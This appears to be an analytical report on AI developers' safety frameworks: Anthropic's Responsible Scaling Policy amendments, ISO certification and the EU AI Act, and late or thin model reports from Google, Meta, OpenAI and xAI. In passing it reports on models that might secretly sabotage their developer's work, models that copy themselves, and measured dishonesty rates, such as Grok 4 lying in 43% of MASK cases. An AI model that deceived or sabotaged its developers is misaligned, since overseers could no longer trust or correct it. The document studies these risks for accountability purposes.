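The Chinese result probably carries over best, because it concerns the same kind of certificate and the same temptation to relax between audits. It also implies that the recruitment company's clients could do a lot of good by asking about its other nine systems. The American result is harder to transfer. Potoski and Prakash could measure compliance against existing environmental law, and factories report emissions in comparable units. AI has no equivalent record of harm for comparing certified and uncertified developers.

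### The EU AI Act and the case for outside audit

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run quality and risk management systems. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the European Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) advertises a European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 for sale, but publication as a European standard does not by itself create that presumption.

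European experts have doubted that ISO/IEC 42001 fits the EU AI Act. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the Commission's Joint Research Centre argued that standards for the Act must address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas existing international work on AI risk management focuses on the organisation and its objectives. European standards bodies later drafted a separate quality management standard, prEN 18286, for the Act.

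The text of ISO/IEC 42001 partly supports the objection. The organisation identifies risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives", so public harm fits most naturally into the assessment when it is also a problem for the company. But the organisation must also assess consequences for individuals and societies and take the results into account. The mismatch over scope looks more serious. A provider can leave a high-risk system out of its management system and still obtain an ISO certificate, even though the Act applies to that system.

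Defenders of certification have a strong argument that even an imperfect audit constrains a company more than its own safety policy does. A certifier can demand records, reject a company's reasons and withdraw the certificate, while the outside review that Anthropic has committed to carries no comparable penalty. Certification also has an appeals process that excludes the original auditors.

However, the requirements that the certifier enforces are much less specific to the dangers that frontier policies address. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 mainly address narrow AI systems and were largely drafted before general-purpose models emerged. A frontier safety framework may commit a developer to holding back a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but no control in Annex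 A of ISO/IEC 42001 requires this.

An AI developer could include its frontier safety framework and its model training in the scope of its ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The auditors would then have to examine whether it had kept to the framework, because ISO/IEC 42006 requires them to confirm, in the main stage of an audit, that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". They would probably struggle to assess compliance with a phrase like "holistic judgment", but they could easily catch a missed deadline or a skipped test that the framework required.

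## Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025: changes made as thresholds came near

Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy three times between September 2023 and May 2025. The company disclosed most of the changes, but some loosened requirements shortly before a model would have had to meet them.

### How the policy worked

In version 1.0, Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covered harmless systems such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the company's models at the time. A model would be ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic had to have protections against theft before training an ASL-3 model and protections against misuse before anyone used it.

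To carry out its promise to pause, Anthropic designed tests that a model would trigger before it became dangerous. If a model triggered one and the next level's protections were not ready, the company would stop training and investigate. It could then decide that the test had been too cautious, but it had to write new tests and amend the policy before resuming training. Even the strictest version of the policy therefore let Anthropic use its own judgement, provided it did so publicly.

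In version 2.0, Anthropic separated capability thresholds from the safeguards they required, and "ASL" came to mean a set of safeguards. Anthropic had to make the case that a model was far enough below a threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it. If the required safeguards were not ready, the company could use simpler interim measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model or delete its files. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until security was good enough.

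The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model had reached a threshold and proposed amendments to the policy. Either of them could settle an unintentional ambiguity. The board had to approve amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up. The company had to inform the board and the Trust of a decision to deploy a model, but did not need their approval.

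The table compares the texts on the points that later caused argument.

| Subject | Earlier text | Later text | In the change log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining ASL-4 | Before training an ASL-3 model (1.0) | Before deploying one (2.0); promise dropped (2.1) | 2.0 no, 2.1 yes |
| Testing interval | Three months (1.0) | Six months of accumulated improvements (2.0) | Yes |
| Passing the autonomy tasks | Triggers ASL-3 (1.0) | Triggers more testing (2.0) | Yes |
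| Automating a junior researcher's work | Assessed "by performance on representative tasks" (2.0) | Phrase removed (2.1) | No |
| Theft by insiders | Controls against most insider risk (2.0) | Controls against "basic" insider risk (2.2) | Yes |
| Preparing for a pause | Manage finances to support one (1.0) | No mention of finances (2.0) | No |

### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, because it expected definitions of more distant levels to go out of date. But it promised to define the ASL-4 tests before it first trained an ASL-3 model, so that it would always know the next stopping point before it passed the current one.

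Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, used this promise to defend the policy against a critic who complained that it did not make clear when the company would pause. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes his reply, which pointed to "a commitment to develop conditions that will halt scaling after ASL-3".

Anthropic weakened the commitment in October 2024. Under version 2.0, it would check an ASL-3 model against "forthcoming" ASL-4 thresholds before deploying it, by which time training would be over. This change was not among the dozen or so entries in the change log.

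In March 2025 Anthropic openly dropped the promise in version 2.1. The company explained that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so defining each level in advance would add needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same version added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic expected this threshold to require ASL-4 protections, but left the content of those protections to a future update.

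Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused it of releasing the model without meeting requirements it had promised to meet. Anthropic answered that its policy did define ASL-4 thresholds and that it had tested the model against them. Obsolete then added a further response from the company to the article, and noted that a marked-up copy of the policy on Anthropic's website discussed the change.

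Anthropic answered only part of the complaint. The 2023 promise covered the warning tests as well as the thresholds, and Anthropic had to fulfil it before training. However, that version of the policy was replaced in October 2024. The version that applied in May 2025 required Anthropic to add any thresholds that ASL-3 safeguards could not handle and check the model against them, and it reported doing both. Releasing Opus 4 therefore did not breach this part of the policy.

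The October 2024 change is better classified as "commitment postponed", and an open amendment followed in March 2025. Anthropic's explanation is a fair reason to stop grouping thresholds into levels, but it does not explain why the company gave up the early deadline, which it could have applied to each threshold separately. Instead, Anthropic promised to describe the safeguards for a threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. This lets the company write a requirement when the model that must meet it is already close.

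### How often to test

Version 1.0 required tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. After overrunning the three-month interval by three days, Anthropic lengthened it to six months.

The new interval is looser than it first appears. Anthropic would "routinely" make a preliminary check on its models. It would carry out a full assessment only if that check showed a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of other improvements, and would then "ideally" finish within about a month.

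*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised the word "routinely" because the policy does not define it. Suppose Anthropic makes a preliminary check five and a half months after its last full assessment and finds that nothing is due. If the next check, two months later, leads to a full assessment that takes a month to finish, the gap between full assessments reaches eight and a half months, compared with three under the original text.

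An Anthropic employee replied that the policy already meant a full assessment at least every six months. The post's author agreed that this was surely the intention and invited the company to say so directly. Anthropic had just promised to clarify ambiguities proactively, but it kept "routinely" in versions 2.1 and 2.2. There is no public evidence that it interpreted the word leniently to delay an assessment, but it knew about the problem and could have fixed it with one sentence.

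The three-day delay in testing was one of four lapses that Anthropic reported in October 2024. A delay that short has little effect on test results. A more serious lapse concerned elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance, because poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. Version 1.0 called for the best elicitation techniques the company knew of, but some tests lacked basic ones, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

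Anthropic judged that there was little risk it had substantially underestimated its models. The LessWrong post disputed this, quoting the company's earlier report on Claude 3, in which the testers expected that they had "substantially under-elicited" its capabilities. The Anthropic employee conceded that the under-elicitation was significant, but said the model was so far below the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to change the result. The post's author had reached the same view about the thresholds. Anthropic had still breached the letter of its policy, although it found and disclosed the breach.

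In another lapse, Anthropic replaced the autonomy tests without amending the policy. The original text seems to have been accidentally ambiguous. It defined ASL-3 as a 50% success rate on the tasks listed in an appendix, but the appendix called its five tasks "examples" and "placeholders" that would almost certainly change. The LessWrong post at first accused Anthropic of misdescribing the threshold, but its author withdrew the accusation and apologised after another commenter worked through the passages.

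The precise version of this rule relied on only five tasks, so a model had to pass three to reach 50%. A model able to pass exactly half of all such tasks would pass two or fewer of the five half the time, and the test would miss it. Anthropic partly compensated by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts. Still, a number in a policy can look more exact than the measurement behind it, which supports Anthropic's case for replacing fixed tests with a broader argument about what a model can do.

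### New and reworded thresholds

In version 2.0, Anthropic turned the autonomy threshold into a "checkpoint". A model able to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours would no longer trigger ASL-3 safeguards automatically. Instead, Anthropic would test it further and "aim" to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly in place. The company said it had set the original threshold before it understood the threats well, and no longer believed this level of ability called for ASL-3.

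It added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which a model could reach in either of two ways. One was to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. The other was to cause a "dramatic acceleration" in progress, which Anthropic defined with a calculation. It estimated that from 2018 to 2024 computing power for training grew 4.2 times a year, better algorithms contributed a factor of 2.8, and improvements after training contributed a factor of 3:

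4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 times a year

Two years of such progress is 35 × 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. A model would cross the threshold if the company observed or projected that much progress in one year.

Part of this figure is an informal estimate, since Anthropic had no published source for the factor of 3. The LessWrong post also pointed out that if computing power kept growing at its usual rate, AI would have to speed up the other kinds of progress by a factor of about 2.7, not 2, to reach the threshold. A company that waited until it saw a thousandfold increase would act late, because progress would be even faster by then.

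A member of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses companies' risk management, called version 2.0 weaker and vaguer than the original. The post's author partly agreed, writing that the AI research threshold was much higher than the autonomy threshold it replaced, but that the weapons threshold had hardly changed.

The author also complained at first that the new security standard described themes where the old one had made specific commitments, and argued that version 2.0 would fail the "LeCun test", which asks whether a policy would be enough if another company adopted it. The author later changed their mind about the specifics, reasoning that nobody yet knew which protections would work best, so committing to particular ones in advance could waste effort. They concluded that a general standard was better, but that a strong version of it would need outside auditors. Anthropic adopted the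 general standard and left the final decision to its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer.

Version 2.1 split the AI research threshold into AI R&D-4, which covered the automation of junior researchers, and AI R&D-5, which covered dramatic acceleration of research. The split made one requirement firmer and another weaker. Under version 2.0, Anthropic "expected" to need an affirmative case, a written argument about the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Version 2.1 required one at AI R&D-4. Anthropic had also expected the combined threshold to require security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the model. For AI R&D-4, version 2.1 required only ASL-3 security, which does not protect against states that specifically target the company.

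Anthropic disclosed these amendments and gave reasons for most of them. The post accepts that no model had crossed the autonomy threshold. The public evidence does not settle how near any model was, so it does not show that Anthropic redefined the threshold as a model approached it.

### Security against insiders

The ASL-3 security standard is meant to prevent theft of a model's weights, the files that contain what it has learned. In version 2.0 Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service.

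On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed this to "basic insider risk", meaning risk from insiders without access to the systems that process model weights. Anyone who had lasting access to those systems, or could request temporary access, counted as a "sophisticated" insider regardless of skill, and the standard did not cover them.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 50 have lasting access to these systems and 250 more can request it. The old wording would require strong controls on nearly all of them, including the 50 who could most easily take the weights, while under the new wording the standard would cover only the other 700. Anthropic has not published its real numbers, but in its change log it described the employees who might be capable of theft as a "relatively small number".

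Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. First, the weapons threat it feared would require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards across the board, was more likely than theft to give them that access. Second, it said the danger at AI R&D-4 came mainly from an AI system sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

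The second reason is sound but limited. The first is weaker, since one thief could post the weights online and give everyone a copy without safeguards. In 2023, Anthropic itself treated the theft of an ASL-3 model by a malicious or careless actor as posing a significant risk of catastrophe. It could reasonably have changed its mind about the size of that risk, but it did not publish an estimate.

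Critics objected most strongly to the timing. Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and, as a precaution, applied the ASL-3 standard for the first time. The company had been preparing the standard in anticipation of such models, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It must have known when it changed the wording that it would soon have to show that it met the standard. If it had not met the old wording, it would have had to adopt interim measures giving equal assurance or restrict the model.

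Anthropic could have taken a stricter course by keeping the existing text. It disclosed the change before acting on it, with a marked-up copy and an explanation, although its website called the change a "minor revision". Anthropic therefore amended its policy openly rather than reading it leniently. None of the usual findings fits exactly, because Anthropic lowered a safeguard without changing the danger level. The closest is "threshold redefined", since the change similarly made a requirement easier to meet just before it applied. The evidence does not show whether Anthropic would have failed the old standard.

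In 2023 Anthropic also promised to publish a fuller list of its ASL-2 security measures after a forthcoming report from the research organisation RAND. According to a comment on the LessWrong post, RAND published the report in late May 2024, but Anthropic never published the list. The promise had no deadline, and Anthropic left it out of version 2.0 of the policy that October. This is a clearer example of a postponed commitment than the dispute over ASL-4, although it was much less important.

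### Deciding whether AI could replace a researcher

In version 2.0, Anthropic said it would judge whether a model could automate a junior researcher's work "by performance on representative tasks". It removed those words in version 2.1 without mentioning the change in the change log, a small breach of its promise in version 2.0 to record "any differences from the prior draft" there. The definition of the threshold no longer specified how to measure it, though Anthropic still had to test models because another section called for "strong evidence" from empirical tests.

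The policy also allowed Anthropic to rule out both AI research thresholds by showing that a model had not reached the checkpoint for two-to-eight-hour software tasks. Once models could do such tasks, the company had to assess the full threshold, which is far harder. A junior researcher's job includes choosing what to work on, noticing mistakes and following a project for months, and short tasks test little of that.

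On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", as it had already noted in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's strict default put the burden of proof on the company. A footnote anticipated a long period in which Anthropic might be unable to rule out a risk and would apply the safeguards anyway. An informed reader could have argued before seeing any results that subjective assessments are not "strong evidence", and that Anthropic should therefore have treated Opus 4.6 as an AI R&D-4 model.

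Anthropic took the less demanding view but did not rely on it completely. When it launched Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. These reports examine whether a model might secretly undermine the company's work. Anthropic published the report for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced its decision on the threshold. Declaring the threshold crossed might have made little practical difference, because it would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and an affirmative case covering much of the same ground as the report.

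Declaring the threshold crossed would still have made a difference. The policy required an affirmative case explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risks "to acceptable levels", whereas the reports came from a separate commitment that the company could define for itself. By declaring the threshold crossed, Anthropic would also have told governments and competitors that AI could now do a junior researcher's job. GovAI reports that the company later argued its old policy had created a perverse incentive not to declare thresholds crossed, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

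*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues more harshly that with Opus 4.6 the company already seemed to be deciding mostly on whether its own arguments sounded reasonable to it. The policy allowed something close to this. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to decide whether the company had "sufficiently established" its case, and an outsider cannot show that they did not honestly believe it had.

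This is the strongest candidate for lenient self-interpretation among Anthropic's decisions under these versions, because the company was applying an existing rule to a pending decision and could have read it more strictly. The public evidence does not prove that Anthropic was lenient, and the company itself disclosed the doubts that make the case arguable. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, including the AI R&D-4 threshold, so it never had to make the same decision about a more capable model.

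## Late frameworks and missing reports at Google, xAI, Meta and OpenAI

Anthropic's disputes were mostly about changes to a policy it had written for itself. Google, OpenAI, xAI and Meta had also made promises to governments, and in 2025 critics accused all four of publishing less about their models than they had promised, or publishing it late. Google and OpenAI each justified a missing report by how they classified the model. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". xAI missed a deadline it had set for itself, which did not depend on flexible wording.

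### What the companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by the UK and South Korea, sixteen companies, including Google, xAI, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to voluntary commitments, which the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. "In the extreme", if the company could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model. The UK government featured this last promise prominently in its press release.

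The text left the signatories a good deal of latitude:

- The promises cover only "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".
- A company must assess a model's risks before "deploying" it, but the text does not define deployment.
- It should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".
- It must explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks.
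- It can withhold information if publishing would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.
- Its approach "may evolve", provided it explains the changes publicly.

The companies also agreed to "publicly report" what their models can and cannot do, but the text sets no date for these reports. A company can therefore release a model and publish its test results a month later without missing a deadline.

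The deadline for frameworks was much firmer, but several companies missed it. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported on 19 February that most signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies that December. Only ten were among the original sixteen signatories. If the count is complete, the other six, including Samsung and Mistral AI, had still not published one ten months after the deadline. "By the upcoming AI Summit in France" cannot reasonably be read to allow that, so the finding for them is "breach".

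### Google's "experimental" model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, although it claimed the model beat its rivals on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said the release was "experimental". According to TIME, Doshi said such releases let Google offer a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and that a card would follow at the full launch. Yet Google had already given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying "we want to ...".

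The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, when Google changed the label from "experimental" to "preview". It had only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April Google replaced it with a 17-page version with specific results, including "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking.

Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, quote a Google DeepMind statement that the company had tested the model before releasing it. If so, Google met the Seoul requirement to assess risks before deployment, under any definition of "deployment". The Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing the results.

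The delay is harder to reconcile with an older pledge. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other developers promised to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. Google's own benchmark claims put Gemini 2.5 Pro in that group, so whether Google kept the pledge depends on whether an experimental release counts as a "major public release". It did if the experimental label means that the report was due only with the finished product, but not if a release is public once the public can use it.

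Google could reasonably have taken the stricter reading, and Doshi's defence depended on the release being limited, which it no longer was. This is a clearer case of lenient self-interpretation than Anthropic's decision on Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had to make a difficult judgement about a model's abilities, while Google only had to decide whether a product with hundreds of millions of potential users was public. The finding is "commitment postponed".

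A staged release lets a company learn from early users, and a card on an unfinished model may soon be out of date. But by Google's account the tests were complete, so it could have published the results on the first day and updated them later. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, thought the thin first card suggested Google had not finished its safety testing. If so, that would be more serious, because it would also call into question the assessment that Google owed under the Seoul commitments.

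### The lawmakers' letter and Google's reply

On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI published a letter in which 60 UK parliamentarians called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as when a model becomes publicly accessible. They also wanted a set timetable for safety reports and the names of any outside testers.

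Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that all its models, including Gemini 2.5, go through "rigorous safety checks". It said that outside testers carry out some of these checks, and named the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. Google also gave TIME the names of three private testers, but said that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. Someone who read only the reply could easily have assumed that the government had checked the model before its release.

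PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* treats this as the more definite failure. The group says Google broke only the spirit of its promise to assess risks, but explicitly broke its promise to explain how outsiders take part, because it did not answer when reporters asked about government testing in April. The words "how, if at all" allow a company to answer that no government took part, but do not obviously allow it to give no answer. Google could argue that the clause requires a general account of its methods, not a list of testers for each model. The clause also sets no deadline. The evidence therefore does not show a clear breach, although Google took about five months to give an answer that would have fitted in one sentence.

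Google also told Kahn and Nolan in April that it would publish a fuller report "once per model family", and it released a longer report on Gemini 2.5 in late June. "Family" is also vague, and Bankston pointed out that Google might use it to skip reports on versions adapted for tasks such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

### Meta's short report on Llama 4

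Meta released Llama 4 that same spring with a model card of about the same length and detail as Google's first one, according to Kahn and Nolan, and AI safety researchers criticised it on the same grounds. The card was short but not late. The Seoul commitments set no minimum length and do not list the tests a report must cover, so Meta could meet the promise to "publicly report" with a few pages. A stricter reader would say that the promise is meant to let outsiders understand the risks, and that a card without detailed safety results does not achieve this.

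The thin report also makes a more important promise hard to check. As a signatory, Meta agreed to processes under which it would develop and deploy a model further only if it judged that the remaining risks would stay below its thresholds. By March 2025 it had published a Frontier AI Framework (METR, 2025). But Meta itself judges the remaining risk, so it has to hold back a model only if it concludes that the model is dangerous. Without detailed test results, outsiders can't tell whether Llama 4 came near a threshold or how carefully Meta checked.

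Meta took the easier path on reporting. Whether it applied its release limits leniently is "not shown".

### OpenAI and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the model "is not a frontier model" and would therefore not get its own system card. Kahn and Nolan explain that OpenAI did not consider it a frontier model because the company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. OpenAI released those two models, with a safety report, two days after GPT-4.1.

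The wording of OpenAI's commitments gives its position considerable support. The Seoul definition covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which OpenAI had also joined, apply only to models that are "overall more powerful" than those already available. A model that scores lower than OpenAI's other models on many tests can reasonably fall outside both.

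A stricter reading would compare models one ability at a time. The Seoul text refers to "the capabilities present in the most advanced models" without saying which capabilities count or whether a model must match all of them. GPT-4.1 was especially good at programming. In tests by OpenAI, human graders preferred its websites to those of GPT-4o, an earlier model, 80% of the time. OpenAI's published safety evaluation of GPT-4o had found some risks below its threshold for withholding a model. Kahn and Nolan observe that, without a new report, outsiders could not tell whether the risks of the more capable GPT-4.1 were still below that threshold.

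The problem is mainly the definition, which compares a model with its rivals rather than with a level of danger. For example, if a model's abilities could be scored from 0 to 100, serious danger might begin at 60. In January the best model scores 50, and a company releases one that scores 55. It is a frontier model and needs a report. By June the best model scores 75, and the company releases another that scores 70. This one is not a frontier model, so it needs no report, even though it is past the danger level and the January model was not.

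OpenAI reached its conclusion without a forced reading of the text, and it announced the decision and the reason at once. The finding is "easier path taken". OpenAI could still have published a short card, perhaps comparing the new model's results with GPT-4o's, with little extra work because it had tested both models.

When OpenAI later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it still maintained that the model did not need the full safety report of a frontier model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. As a partial concession, it opened a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish internal test results more often. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left it available to developers, according to its *Model Release Notes*. It has continued to publish system cards for its leading models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026.

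### xAI's draft framework and Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published its framework in February 2025 as a draft. It promised a final version by 10 May and missed that date, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported after The Midas Project noticed. The next version, by xAI (2025), has the date 20 August, which makes it 102 days late. A company cannot interpret its way out of a calendar date, and xAI did not try. This was a breach of its own timetable.

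The word "draft" matters more for the Seoul deadline. xAI can argue that its published draft counts as a published framework, since the commitments do not require a final one. But signatories were supposed to use their frameworks to show how they were keeping their promises. According to TipRanks' *xAI misses deadline for AI safety framework amidst criticism*, critics complained that the draft lacked specific ways to reduce risks and applied only to models not yet in development.

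That restriction excluded Grok 4, xAI's next flagship model, from the only safety policy the company had published. In a later version of its framework, xAI (2025) disclosed that it had begun training Grok 4 in about September 2024, five months before the draft, so the model was already in development.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. It did not reply when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a card existed or would appear. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered whether the tests, if xAI had done them properly, would have shown a need for more safeguards.

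xAI had not joined the 2023 White House pledge, and the Seoul text gave it no date for a report, so it could have argued that it was free to publish later. It made no such argument. A card for Grok 4 existed by 17 November, because xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) refers to it. The finding is "commitment postponed", but the silence makes it impossible to say whether xAI was relying on any reading of its promises.

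### xAI's numerical limits

The version of its framework that xAI issued on 30 December 2025 is unusually precise in places. To be released, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It must also be dishonest in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with the beliefs it expresses without that pressure.

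xAI's limit is precise but easy to meet. Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases on MASK and would have passed. In the same document, xAI also wrote that the benefits of a release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". It gives the sensible example of a model that would be dangerous in the hands of hackers but might do more good than harm if only trusted defenders could use it. But the sentence isn't limited to trusted users, so xAI could also use it to justify releasing a model to everyone after a bad result.

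Outsiders have only sometimes been able to check whether the company meets these limits. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, reported a dishonesty rate of 27%, well inside the limit. For biology and chemistry, it said only that the filter refuses "almost all" direct requests, which is too vague to compare with the 5% limit. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), issued in July under the company's new trading name, reported that Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology questions and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry questions. It therefore failed to refuse about 2% and 3%, which would satisfy the limit if the questions are comparable to those in the framework.

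The July card is weaker on honesty. SpaceXAI described the MASK result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", whereas in December it had been a condition for release. The company had also changed the grading so that obvious role-playing no longer counted as lying. Grok 4.5 scored 0.67%, so the decision to release it did not depend on either change. But if a future model scored above the 50% limit, the company would not have to hold it back, because the result would only be an indicator. Unless the company amended its framework between December and July, it read a firm condition as a loose one. Since Grok 4.5 would have met the firm condition anyway, carelessness is at least as likely an explanation as a wish to escape the limit.

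SpaceXAI also called Grok 4.5's knowledge of dangerous biology "sub-threshold". The model scored 65.5% on a test of practical virology, up from 54% for Grok 4.20 and far above the human baseline of 22%. The December framework lists that test but sets no threshold for it, with only a promise to add more thresholds later. Readers therefore cannot tell which threshold the model was below.

### Which delays better wording could prevent

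xAI's reports have also continued to arrive after its models. Grok 4.20 opened to developers on 10 March 2026, according to AI CERTs' *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push*, four weeks before the date on its card, and QOSHE's *Grok 4.20 Beta 2 Powers xAI Advances as Model Tops Benchmarks* (2026) still called it a "beta" in April. Neither is a strong source. The dates for Grok 4.5 are firmer. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) gave 9 July as the day of its public release, and the card is dated 14 July.

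| Release | Wait for a safety report | Label on the release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research, February 2025 | 22 days | None |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 22 days | "Experimental" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No separate report planned | "Not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | Still missing on 17 July | None |
| xAI's Grok 4.20, March 2026 | About four weeks | "Beta" |
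| xAI's Grok 4.5, July 2026 | Five days | None |

TIME reports that OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research three weeks late, the same delay as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the meantime, OpenAI assured the public that it had done "rigorous safety testing". If a company's promise to publish has no date, it can evidently delay a report this long without giving the product a special label.

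Under a promise to publish on the day of release, the delays for Deep Research, Grok 4 and Grok 4.5 would be clear breaches. The promise might not have changed anything for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google could have said the real release was still to come. The lawmakers' definition of deployment would address this by making the deadline depend on whether people can use the model, not on what the company calls it.

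Neither change would have produced a report on GPT-4.1, because OpenAI treated that model as outside the promise. To cover it, the signatories would need a definition of "frontier" that does not depend on how capable competitors' models are. They could, for example, promise a report on any general-purpose model that is clearly more capable than the last one they reported on. GPT-4.1 would have qualified, since OpenAI advertised it as an improvement on GPT-4o.

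A few weeks' delay also matters more now that companies release models faster. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, only 34 days after Grok 4.5 (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026), and Grok 4.7 followed in September (Deutscher, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, 2026). If Grok 4.5's card had taken as long as Grok 4.20's, users would have had less than a week to read it before Grok 4.6 came out.

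## OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex: a dispute over one ambiguous requirement

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It treated the model as having High capability in cybersecurity, though it was not sure the model had reached that level. The company's framework lists safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, among the requirements for such models. OpenAI decided that this requirement did not apply and acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A watchdog group accused the company of violating its framework and thereby breaking a new California law.

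### How the Preparedness Framework works

Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI calls the three areas with High and Critical thresholds "tracked categories" and lists safeguards for each threshold. It tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

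OpenAI also studies five "research categories" that do not yet meet those criteria. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had previously tracked a broader category, Model Autonomy, but in version 2 it split this up and moved long-range autonomy to the research list because it considered the threat models too immature for full scrutiny. Long-range autonomy therefore has no High or Critical threshold, and OpenAI's promise to publish test results mentions only the tracked categories.

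Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. For a High model they also write a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the model could cause severe harm, what measures would prevent it and how much risk remains. The group then makes its recommendation to the chief executive or someone they designate.

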